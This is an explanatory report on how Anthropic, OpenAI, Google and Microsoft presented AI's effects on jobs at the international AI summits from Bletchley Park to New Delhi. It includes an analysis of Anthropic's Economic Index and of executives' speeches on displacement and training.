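# How AI companies have presented the effects of AI on jobs at international AI summits

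## The summits and the place of jobs on their agendas

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025 and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth is due in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit, governments agree on a non-binding declaration, which the host supplements with scientific reports, side conferences and written promises from companies.

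The summits have grown much larger, and their focus has changed. About 150 representatives of governments, industry, universities and civil society attended the Bletchley Park summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The New Delhi summit drew roughly 600,000 people, 22 heads of state or government and more than 300 exhibitors, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. The collection describes a shift from the existential risks of advanced AI to its spread and practical use.

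Companies were included from the start because governments wanted to test the most capable models before release, and only the developers could provide them. On the second day at Bletchley, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and several others joined ten countries and the EU for a session on this. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. Summits cannot compel companies to act, and voluntary pledges became the usual way to get commitments from them. By New Delhi, executives were also coming to exhibit and make announcements. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment boost at $200 billion.

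This report mainly covers how four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, presented labour disruption, meaning job losses, reduced hiring, lower pay or forced changes of occupation caused by AI. Their statements are easier to understand when compared with what governments were willing to put in writing.

### Bletchley Park: employment between housing and transport

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on the text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The word "employment" appears in it once, in a list of "domains of daily life" where AI systems are already used. The signatories later add that AI poses significant risks, "including in those domains", but they say nothing more direct about jobs. They were probably thinking more of biased hiring software than of job losses, since the concerns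 they go on to list include fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human oversight. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

The chair's summary does mention jobs, in a passage on skills and talent. Participants discussed how people could acquire the skills to use AI and "to benefit from the newly created jobs". Neither of these two documents mentions that anyone expected existing jobs to disappear.

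Before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, had complained in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it had "marginalised" the communities and workers whom AI affected most. The TUC, the British trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, and the American federation AFL-CIO signed it. The signatories objected partly to who would attend and partly to what would be discussed. In a statement included in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Kate Bell of the TUC pointed out that AI was already affecting "how we work, how we're hired and who gets fired".

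The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) notes that the British hosts left work off the summit's formal agenda, although it featured heavily in the executive order on AI that the US government announced just beforehand.

The best-known remarks on jobs came after the sessions had ended. On the evening of 2 November, Sunak interviewed Musk at Lancaster House in London (Henshall, 2023) and asked him about AI in the workplace. Musk answered, "There will come a point where no job is needed" (ITV, *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time*, 2023). He predicted an "age of abundance" and a "universal high income", and thought one challenge would be finding meaning in life. Sunak replied that he believed work gives people meaning. He conceded, as The Independent reported, that the risk to jobs was causing "anxiety", and suggested that people think of AI as a "co-pilot".

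Musk predicted the largest possible disruption to jobs but was cheerful about it. He gave no date for it and used the phrase "universal high income" without specifying who would pay. He assumed people would have this income and treated the remaining problem as philosophical. Sunak took the more conventional view that people would keep their jobs and have better tools.

### Seoul: talent, productivity and a pledge from the companies

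At Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusivity to the safety agenda. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and it contains nothing on jobs. The longer statement that ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the next day mentions work three times, always under the heading of innovation. Both texts are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

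The ministers first recognised a role for governments in "workforce development for AI innovation". They then backed AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to "revolutionize productivity" and to "reduce the burden on employees while protecting rights and safety". They gave employee protection only half a clause, but this was more than Bletchley had produced. Finally, they welcomed efforts to explore how workers could be "upskilled and reskilled to be confident users and developers of AI". (Reskilling is training for changed or different jobs.) They gave the purpose of this training as "to enhance innovation and productivity", and mentioned it in a paragraph about AI's environmental footprint, between sentences on energy consumption and low-power chips.

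Companies signed two documents at Seoul. Sixteen of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models. AGORA's full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no reference to employment, jobs or workers. The closest passage is a promise to "prioritize research on societal risks", which may or may not cover unemployment.

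The commitments nevertheless show how specific these companies can be. The companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Any promises the same companies made about work can fairly be judged by whether they also include a deadline, a public document and a condition for stopping.

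At Seoul, the companies made their promises about work in the other document, the Business Pledge of 22 May. Fourteen companies joined it at the time, again including all four, and Cisco followed in August. The text in the "World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), commits the signatories to "fostering the education and cultivation of professional talents", through measures such as internships and workplace support. It also commits them to contribute to "job creation" through networks between universities and industry, and to bring AI into traditional industries, "thus revolutionizing productivity".

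The pledge does not require signatories to train a particular number of people, or anyone outside the AI industry's own supply of talent. It sets no deadline for the training and includes no way to check it. It mentions jobs only as something AI will create. The companies did not deny that AI might also eliminate some, but the pledge does not mention that possibility.

### Paris: work becomes a priority

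The Paris statement was the first in the series to make work a subject in its own right. The fourth of its six priorities was "Encouraging AI deployment that positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". Its signatories also recognised that they needed to know more about "the impacts of AI in the job market" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). A network of observatories was to supply that knowledge. Australia joined the network, which its Department of Industry, Science and Resources described in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge, building capacity and dialogue.

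In the statement, governments finally admitted that they did not know how AI was affecting employment and needed to find out. Under the same sentence, the observatories must also use AI to foster productivity, skills, working conditions and "social dialogue", the European term for talks between employers and workers' representatives, so they have to study the technology and encourage it at the same time. The statement made governments responsible for studying AI's effects on jobs and gave no role to AI companies, which hold the records of how people use their systems.

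Neither the United States, where all four companies are based, nor the United Kingdom signed the declaration, the only one with a serious passage on labour markets. Singh and colleagues report that the British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more on national security, while the American vice president attacked excessive regulation. Neither objection concerned jobs.

The programme also included an international conference on labour, held by the French Ministry of Labour on 10 February. The conference programme, *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), lists the head of AI at Schneider Electric, an industrial company, among the opening speakers. Some unions were dissatisfied with this. VOA's *On sidelines of AI Summit in Paris, unions denounce its harmful effects* (2025) describes a "counter-summit" on the technology's risks, which President Macron faced as he called for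 more investment in AI.

### New Delhi: from displacement to skills

India's organisers began with franker language than any earlier host. IndiaAI's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Background Note* describes "concerns about job displacement, skills obsolescence, and widening inequalities" and calls the problem especially acute in developing economies, which lack the means to retrain people. It calls for mechanisms to ensure that productivity gains "are shared broadly across society". Human capital was the first of the summit's seven themes.

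Little of this reached the New Delhi Declaration of 19 February 2026. The text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "job", "worker", "employment" or "labour". Its paragraph on human capital, the sixth of seven thematic paragraphs, begins with the need for "equipping individuals with relevant skills". The participants then "take note" of (in diplomatic usage, acknowledge the existence of) a set of voluntary principles on reskilling and a "playbook on AI workforce development". According to NDTV's *85 countries rally behind New Delhi Declaration*, these are meant to help governments and institutions prepare workers and officials for an economy that runs on AI.

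The background note presented displacement as the problem and skills as part of the answer. The declaration keeps skills but leaves out displacement. The paragraph's position should not be given too much weight, since the preamble still puts human capital first, but the omission of displacement is harder to explain away. Ninety-two countries and organisations, including the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed the declaration. Vaguer language on labour may have helped win their endorsement, but the texts alone cannot show whether it did.

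### Three ways of handling labour disruption, and a fourth

Companies at these summits can treat labour disruption as something to measure, something to reassure people about, or something secondary to innovation. A single speech can do more than one of these, so each needs to be checked for separately.

A company counts as measuring only if it has promised to publish evidence about work even if that evidence shows harm. Calling for research does not count, nor does publishing figures that could only make its product look good. Two possible examples are Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks for which people use its Claude models, and the companies' joint promise at New Delhi to publish data on AI use.

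A speaker counts as reassuring if they predict a good outcome or offer training as the remedy. At the New Delhi summit, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said, "Do not expect a massive negative impact of AI on jobs," and predicted many more new roles, according to People Matters' *AI Impact Summit* (2026). This counts as reassurance even if his forecast proves correct, because the test is how the speaker responds to the worry, and a speaker can use a true forecast to close the subject. Offering training also counts because it assumes that there will be a job afterwards.

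A single sentence rarely shows that jobs are secondary to investment and innovation. It is clearer from the order, length and concreteness of what is said about each. Concreteness is the best guide, since speechwriters reorder paragraphs for many reasons but seldom include a number by accident. Around the time of the New Delhi summit, India set a target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs, by the end of 2026. The summit's declaration contains no comparable figure for how many people to retrain.

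None of the three responses offers workers protection or a share of the gains, which they might want from the company. Such an offer would be a fourth response, against which the other three can be judged, and it was available at the summits. More than 70 employers signed a pledge at Paris, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). The text, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), commits them to involve worker representatives in decisions about AI, "including through collective bargaining", and to protect staff from the misuse of digital surveillance. Suppliers of AI systems would also have to respect standards, including living wages, for the people who prepare their data.

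The pledge also covers reskilling, but "in collaboration with unions and employer organisations", so that workers have some say in what the training is for. Much of the wording is soft ("promote", "support", "foster"), and the employers agreed to monitor their own progress, with a working group to propose indicators by September 2025. Christy Hoffman, who leads UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, welcomed the pledge but said it was "not a replacement for regulation".

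## Anthropic at Paris: the Economic Index and the call to monitor jobs

Anthropic published the first report of its Economic Index on 10 February 2025, the day of the French labour ministry's conference at the Paris summit. In the launch post, Anthropic (2025) promised to repeat the analysis over time and keep releasing the results and data. As the summit ended, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to the Index as an example of what governments should be doing themselves.

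### Amodei's two requests to governments

In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei thanked the French hosts but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He listed three issues that he said should top the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies ahead in AI, the security risks of advanced models, and economic disruption. Jobs came third and took up one paragraph, but in it he wrote that AI "could represent the largest change to the global labor market in human history". He was thinking of systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he expected possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

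He asked governments to use their "much greater resources" to measure and monitor AI's economic effects now, and to "eventually" enact policy so that everyone shares in the benefits. He could offer the Index as a working model for the measurement. He gave no date for the policy and did not say whether he meant taxes, wage insurance or something else.

There is a case for monitoring jobs before legislating, because in early 2025 nobody knew which workers AI would affect first. A government that legislates without knowing this may protect the wrong ones. But Amodei also wrote that "time is short". If the change comes as fast as he expected, a government that waits for clear evidence will have little time to act.

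He was more demanding about security, where he wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, but he did not ask them to make companies disclose anything about jobs. He also did not mention the new network of observatories, which would need records like Anthropic's to count how people use AI. He raised the subject of sharing the gains, which most company statements at the summits avoid, but he left it to governments and offered nothing from Anthropic.

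### How the first report assigns conversations to occupations

The Index relies on usage data, meaning anonymised, aggregated records of what people ask an AI system to do. For *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) took one million conversations held from 16 to 23 December 2024 on Claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. They included only free and individual paid accounts, leaving out business customers because they wanted to study individuals. They then used a small Claude model to identify conversations that might involve an occupational task and set aside the rest.

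To protect privacy, Anthropic used a tool called Clio, which has Claude summarise and group the conversations so that staff see only the totals. Anthropic also dropped any task that appeared in fewer than 15 conversations or came from fewer than five accounts.

The researchers then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks, too many for the model to consider at once, so the researchers had Claude arrange them in a tree with 12 broad groups, 474 narrower ones and then the individual tasks. For each conversation, Claude picked a broad group, then a narrower group within it, then a task. The researchers credited the conversation to the occupation that O*NET links to that task, or divided it equally if there were several. This method doesn't take the user's own job into account, so a teenager's request to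 fix a faulty program adds to the count for programmers.

Claude also sorted the conversations by how the person worked with it. Two patterns count as automation, where the person hands over the task and does little else. In "directive" use, the person asks for a finished product, such as a formatted document. In a "feedback loop", the person mostly passes error messages back to the model until the result works. Augmentation, where the person and the model work on the task together, has three patterns: refining a draft over several rounds, asking for an explanation, and having Claude check work already done.

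Handa and colleagues had reviewers check 150 examples of each kind of classification. The reviewers judged 86% of the task assignments acceptable and 90.7% of the automation and augmentation labels the best available. The examples came from conversations that users had sent in as feedback, which staff may read and which probably differ somewhat from ordinary conversations.

### What the first report found

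Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for the largest share of conversations, 37.2%, but employ 3.4% of American workers. Transport occupations employ 9.1% of workers and accounted for 0.3% of conversations. Use was highest for fairly well-paid work such as programming, and low for both the lowest-paid occupations, such as shampooers, and the highest-paid, such as obstetricians.

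About 36% of occupations showed AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half and 4% in at least three quarters. Physical therapists only just reached a quarter, because people used Claude for tasks such as research and patient education, but not for treatment.

A task counted as showing AI use if it appeared in at least 15 of the million conversations, from at least five accounts anywhere in the world. The 36% figure therefore does not mean that a third of workers use AI, or that anyone in a given occupation uses it for a quarter of the working day.

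### Why a count of conversations is not a count of jobs

The report would show the same 43% automation whether or not any jobs had been lost. In a sample of 1,000 conversations with that split, 430 would be automation. If these came from 430 office workers who each had Claude draft one memo and spent the time they saved on other work, no jobs would have been lost. If they came from ten small firms that each dismissed their only copywriter and produced 43 texts with Claude instead, ten jobs would have been lost. If they came from ten firms that had never paid for such texts before, nobody would have lost anything.

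The other 570 conversations could also harm workers. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) describes an exchange about this between the economist Jason Furman and Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, at a Harvard forum in September 2026. Furman asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, since it would augment Furman's work and displace the assistant. The Index would show only the effect on Furman's work.

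Estimating effects on jobs from conversations with Claude would require knowing how much working time Claude saved, whether the employer wanted more output once it became cheaper, and what the employer then did about staffing. Employment data, such as payroll records and household surveys, show who has work, who is looking for it and who has just started a job, but they are poor at showing why. The two kinds of data complement each other, and most of the later improvements to Anthropic's research come from combining them.

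The company acknowledged several other weaknesses. Its researchers cannot see what people do with Claude's answers, so a memo that someone later rewrites completely still counts as automation. They also cannot tell whether someone asking for help with a novel is a professional or a hobbyist. Because O*NET is a fixed American list, it leaves out new kinds of work that AI might create. Anthropic markets Claude for coding, which is one reason it did not present its users as representative of all AI users.

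Handa and colleagues answered some of these doubts with further checks. Counting accounts instead of conversations hardly changed the mix of occupations, so the dominance of software does not come only from programmers opening many short chats. Anthropic also released the dataset, invited criticism from economists and declined to draw policy conclusions. Its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, called a later release of data "one way we live that value of transparency" in Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). Outside researchers can usefully combine the figures with data on wages or employment. But they receive Claude's labels without the conversations, so they cannot test whether a different model, or a person, would have labelled the conversations differently.

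### Business customers and a shifting split

In September 2025, *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added one million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Automation made up 77% of this business use, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The first report's lean towards augmentation came from a sample that excluded these API customers, who automate most.

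On Claude.ai, automation overtook augmentation for the first time, by 49% to 47%. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that it had switched to a newer model for the labelling. When it ran the older model on the same data, automation was 45%. Directive use had risen under both models, so the trend was probably real, but the switch raised the automation figure by four points, twice the gap between automation and augmentation.

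Anthropic offered two explanations with different consequences for workers. If better models were letting people automate more tasks, workers who do those tasks faced a greater risk of displacement. If users were simply learning to delegate, workers who adapted well might see their wages rise. The usage data were not enough to determine which explanation was correct.

By November 2025 augmentation was ahead of automation again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, because automation's share on the same measure had been 41% at the start of 2025. This edition also added estimates of how complex each task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, what skills were involved and whether the purpose was work, study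 or personal.

With these the researchers could ask what would be left of a job if Claude took over the tasks that people already give it. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. The exercise is hypothetical, but it considers whether the remaining work is better or worse, which a count of jobs would miss.

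The split moved only slightly in February 2026, when augmentation on Claude.ai reached 53%, according to PPC Land. By then it had become a less useful guide to work, partly because personal use had grown from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations. Coding was also moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows on the API, according to Anthropic's March edition (2026), which said this might signal more imminent change for the occupations concerned. The same edition reported that 49% of jobs had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. That figure is a running total across several samples, so it can only rise and is not directly comparable with the 36% from a single week.

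### Adding employment data

In a separate paper in March 2026, Anthropic researchers gave each occupation a score for "observed exposure", based on which of its tasks a language model could in theory speed up and which of those tasks people were already using Claude for at work. The score gave automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, and gave more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

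The researchers then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with an exposure score of zero. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They estimated that the method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would detect a recession confined to office workers. It could miss a smaller effect, and a rise in unemployment that hit all occupations equally would not show up as an effect of AI.

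The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, who started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Older workers showed no such fall, and economists at Stanford had found a similar pattern in payroll data. These young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to college. Still, the result shows a weakness in using unemployment as the main measure, because someone who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to record in the survey and may not count as unemployed at all.

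The newest edition of the Index dates from June 2026. Anthropic (2026) replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling, began to classify what Claude produces, and linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. One in ten respondents thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those attributed this to AI. Respondents worried more about others, with over a third giving a junior colleague a better than 60% chance of losing their job. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security.

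That optimism is weak evidence about workers in general. Around 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and the researchers excluded infrequent users. A translator who has lost clients to Claude and does not use it would not be in the sample. Anthropic wrote that usage data "only carries so much information", and that Claude's impact would be visible in employment and productivity figures as much as in the company's own logs.

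### A company that chooses its own questions

One objection is that Anthropic sells the product whose effects it measures, and decides what to count and what to call it. The best-known figure in the Index, the first report's 57% for augmentation, depends on such a choice. It includes 23 points of "learning", meaning that someone asked Claude to explain something. Had Anthropic put learning in a separate category, automation would have led augmentation by 43% to 34%. Learning can reasonably be counted as augmentation because the person comes away knowing more, but a student who asks Claude may be using it in place of a tutor.

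Anthropic also claimed more in the launch post than the data supported. It took the 57% to mean that AI "was not being used to replace people" in those conversations, though its researchers could not know who would otherwise have done the tasks. It added that the dataset contained no evidence of entire jobs being automated, but a week of chats was very unlikely to contain such evidence.

However, Anthropic also publishes findings that do not flatter it. It reported that automation had overtaken augmentation and that businesses mostly automate. An employer may read those results as an advertisement, but the finding on young workers and a study of Anthropic's own staff are harder to explain that way. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, while the hours worked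 by interactive AI agents had grown to six times those of employees by August.

Anthropic also promised in February 2025 to keep publishing the Index, before anyone could know what later editions would show. It set no timetable and did not commit to any particular question, but the Index still passes the test for measuring.

The rest of the objection concerns questions that nobody has yet asked Anthropic's customers. Figures on how a firm's staffing changed after it began using Claude would come much closer to showing labour disruption than any split between automation and augmentation. Wilmers and colleagues could study this at Anthropic because the company has its own personnel records. Anthropic would need other employers' cooperation to get theirs, whereas a government can require them to report. This is a good argument for Amodei's request that governments do the measuring, and he could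 have made it at Paris.

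## OpenAI, Google and Microsoft: new jobs, training and productivity

Amodei asked governments to measure what AI does to jobs. At the Paris and New Delhi summits, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft spoke mainly about growth and access to the technology. When they discussed jobs, they mostly predicted that new ones would appear or offered to train people for them.

### OpenAI: "new and better things to do"

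A few days before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a statement on what it hoped to discuss there, beginning with economic growth. It gave examples of French organisations using its models, such as the drug maker Sanofi, which wanted to speed up its trials, and described how start-ups were using AI to raise productivity. It then detailed its Seoul promises on safety. It did not mention any risk of people losing work, or the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which covered talent and job creation.

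In an opinion piece for Le Monde, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited jobs as a reason not to interfere with developers. He wrote that anyone who wanted "growth, jobs and progress" had to "allow innovators to innovate" (quoted in Allwork.Space, 2025).

Sam Altman was franker in *Three Observations* (2025), an essay he published the same month, which made points about jobs that OpenAI's summit statement left out. He asked readers to imagine an AI agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days, and then a million such agents in every field of office work. "We will find new things to do," he wrote, but he also thought the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need "early intervention". Workers can bargain because employers need them, and a million virtual colleagues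 would make employers need them less. His one concrete suggestion was a "compute budget", an allowance that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he thought making AI very cheap might achieve much of the same effect.

In New Delhi, Altman devoted about 200 of his roughly 1,300 words to jobs, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). He said that "current jobs are going to get disrupted" and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways". He then reassured the audience that although technology always disrupts jobs, people always find better things to do. He said people from 500 years ago would find today's jobs silly, and he hoped that people 500 years from now would look to us "like impossibly rich people playing games". This comparison leaves out how people who lose their jobs would support themselves in the decades in between.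 Altman also said that nobody yet knew whether countries would need "new forms of social contracts", but he made no proposal and no promise about work.

Elsewhere at the summit, OpenAI did offer to work with leading Indian institutes to train 100,000 developers and students in AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). These people are already close to the technology, much like the "professional talents" of the Seoul pledge.

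Three weeks later, at an infrastructure conference held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington, Altman repeated the line about GPUs and drew a darker conclusion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports that he said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people cannot outwork a GPU. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said. He expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", although he had called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" in December.

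These positions are compatible, since someone can expect AI to harm workers over the next decade but benefit them over the century. But the ministers in New Delhi heard mostly about the long-term benefits, even though they would have to deal with the harm in the coming decade.

### Google: a training fund and the risk of "missing out"

*The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), the prepared text of the Google chief executive's Paris speech, devotes about 125 of its more than 2,000 words to jobs. Jobs came third among four things he said the world needed to address, after building an ecosystem of innovators and adopters and investing in infrastructure. Productivity was part of his case for adoption, and he cited Mario Draghi's report on the European economy to argue that Europe's competitiveness depended on it.

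He was more specific about jobs than Altman. He cited one estimate that generative AI would augment a majority of jobs in Europe while 7% faced automation, and another, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), that augmentation would be six times as common as possible substitution. He then described Google's response, a $120 million fund for AI education that would reach 20,000 people in 24 European countries. The EU's workforce is roughly 200 million, and 7% of that is 14 million people. Not all of them would lose their jobs, and Google had other programmes, but the fund was tiny compared with the problem he had described. Google also expected to spend $75 billion on capital investment that year, more than 600 times the size of the fund.

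He ended by saying that "the biggest risk could be missing out" and that each generation's fears about new technology almost always prove wrong. In remarks prepared for the same day, Christy Hoffman of UNI Global Union said that even modest projections had AI displacing "many millions" within five years, and that "we can't sweep those people under the rug", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

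The ILO's chief was closer to Pichai on the overall number of jobs. According to Dawn's *Paris summit grapples with real-world impact of AI* (2025), he did not see immediate, widespread job destruction as the main danger, but he warned that AI could reinforce disparities between men and women. Pichai's six-to-one ratio does not show who holds the jobs at risk.

A year later, in New Delhi, Pichai (2026) spent about 75 words on jobs in *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, a speech of under 1,000 words. He said that AI would "undeniably reshape the workforce", automating some roles, changing others and creating new careers. This time he gave no estimate of how many jobs faced automation. His example of a new career was the professional YouTube creator, an idea that did not exist twenty years ago. He put the number of creators today at "upwards of 60 million" but did not say how many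 make a living from it.

For training, he offered a new Google AI Professional Certificate, available worldwide, and said Google had trained 100 million people in digital skills. He had given the same total in Paris a year before. It may be a round number, but readers can't tell from it how many people Google trained between the summits.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was a little less reassuring outside the summit. Lichtenberg reports that in an interview with Fortune a few weeks before Altman's Washington appearance, Hassabis predicted a shakeout over the next ten years, followed by a "kind of new renaissance".

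### Microsoft: twenty million trainees and an eighteen-month forecast

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, led its delegation to Paris. In Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, she wrote that the future of work had been on the agenda. Her priorities for the following months were scientific research on AI risks, common reporting rules and open-source safety tools. According to Newsday, Microsoft had already promised in May 2024 to train one million people in France by the end of 2027, at a French investment event rather than an AI summit.

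Microsoft talked about jobs far more in New Delhi. Puneet Chandok, its head in India and South Asia, told one session that "AI will not kill jobs, AI will unbundle jobs". He argued that a job is a bundle of tasks and that AI will take away the routine ones, such as sending emails and updating trackers, so that people can build their roles around more valuable skills.

People can still lose their jobs through unbundling. Suppose a firm employs ten clerks and AI takes over 40% of each one's tasks. The firm then needs only six clerks to produce the same output, even though AI cannot do all of anyone's job. It will keep all ten only if it finds a use for two-thirds more output. Chandok did not discuss this, but he said that a company with a problem to solve can now "buy intelligence" where it would once have hired people. He also predicted the end of hourly billing, citing IT services, a large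 employer in India, as one example.

Microsoft's Puneet Chandok advised workers to keep learning. He called skilling "the only oxygen mask" and said anyone who was not learning AI would be "redundant" (Business Today, 2026). The next day he acknowledged that the conversation about jobs was not yet settled (Asoodani, 2026).

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said more about jobs than any other executive here. About 560 of the 1,863 words in the transcript of his keynote, Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026), concern work and what people can become. He said he was willing to bet that jobs would be a bigger part of the next few summits. He also said that people in the hall were mostly enthusiastic about AI, but that many parents outside it were asking what AI would mean for their children, and "we have something to prove" to them. Like Chandok, he recommended training, but he put more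 of the responsibility on employers, who would have to invest in their employees' skills.

Smith also wanted the summits to adopt clear goals and "common measurement systems", and to check each year whether there had been twelve months of progress. He did not say that they should measure employment. Microsoft itself had promised to measure AI's spread. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, by Smith and Crampton, offered the company's usage data to a planned World Bank index of AI adoption. All three companies also signed the New Delhi pledge to publish usage data. An adoption index is useful to governments in poorer countries, but it does not measure whether workers gain or lose, and a rise in it is good news for a company that sells AI.

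Microsoft has made two training pledges that are easy to confuse because both involve 20 million people. In December 2025 it doubled an earlier commitment and promised to equip 20 million people in India with AI skills by 2030. In a separate pledge in July 2025, it had promised to help 20 million people in and beyond the Global South earn AI credentials by 2028. The Asia Group gives 2028 as the deadline for India, probably because it mixed up the two. The new pledge at the summit was a programme to train two million Indian teachers.

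Smith and Crampton report that Microsoft spent more than $2 billion in its last fiscal year on technology and skills programmes for schools and non-profit organisations in the Global South, and more than $8 billion on data centres serving the same countries. Its spending on the programmes was much larger relative to its data centre spending than Google's fund was relative to Google's capital spending, although the $2 billion includes donated technology and discounts on Microsoft's own products.

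A week before Smith's keynote, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, made a forecast that is hard to reconcile with all this. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "within the next 12 to 18 months", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, refers to "all white-collar work", which goes further than his words. Even so, "most" is well above the 40% in the example of the clerks. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, and the Geneva summit is in the middle of that period.

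### The argument from past technologies

The reassurance that these executives offered rests on four premises:

1. Earlier technologies destroyed jobs.
2. New jobs replaced them.
3. AI will follow the same pattern.
4. Training will carry workers from the old jobs to the new ones.

The strongest part of the argument is historical. In Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong point out that people have long predicted machines would leave workers with less to do, and have mostly been wrong. They add that unemployment caused by new technology has usually faded within a couple of years. The article also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it "completely obvious" in 2016 that AI would surpass radiologists within five years. Radiologists are still in short supply, partly because reading scans is only part of their work.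 Indian executives made the same case in New Delhi. Sanjeev Bikhchandani, the founder of the internet company Info Edge, pointed out that Indian banks had brought in computers without causing mass unemployment, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

But the record concerns the total number of jobs, and people can lose their jobs even when that total doesn't fall. At the same event, Vineet Nayar, who chairs the education foundation Sampark, estimated that AI could displace about half of current roles and create as many new ones. If he is right, about half the workforce would have to find a different job even though total employment would not change.

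Smith's favourite example has a similar gap. He said that washing a load of laundry took someone, almost always a woman, six to eight hours before the washing machine and 30 minutes with it, so people washed their clothes more often and still had time left for other things. A woman who did her own family's washing kept the time she saved, but one who washed other people's clothes for money would have lost customers. An employee whose work AI speeds up may be in either position, depending on whether the employer gives back the time, asks for more work or cuts staff.

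The premise that AI will follow the old pattern is the most doubtful, and the best reasons to doubt it come from the companies' own statements. When machines took over weaving or bookkeeping, goods became cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that took human workers to produce. That last step requires work that the machine cannot do. Altman relied on the historical pattern in his New Delhi keynote, but he also said there that a superintelligence would eventually outperform any chief executive and the best scientists, and that early versions might be a couple of years away. A system that can do that could presumably do most of the new jobs as well. According to Lokmat Times' *AI will reshape jobs, not eliminate them* (2026), Chandok told his audience that AI was unlike the internet, mobile phones or cloud computing. That claim makes it difficult to use earlier technologies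 to predict what AI will do to employment.

Altman answered that people are "hardwired to care about other people much more than we care about machines". This is plausible. Customers may still want a human nurse, teacher or barman even when a machine is as good, and that would permanently protect some jobs from AI. But it might not protect enough jobs at decent pay, because few people care whether a human does work such as preparing their tax return.

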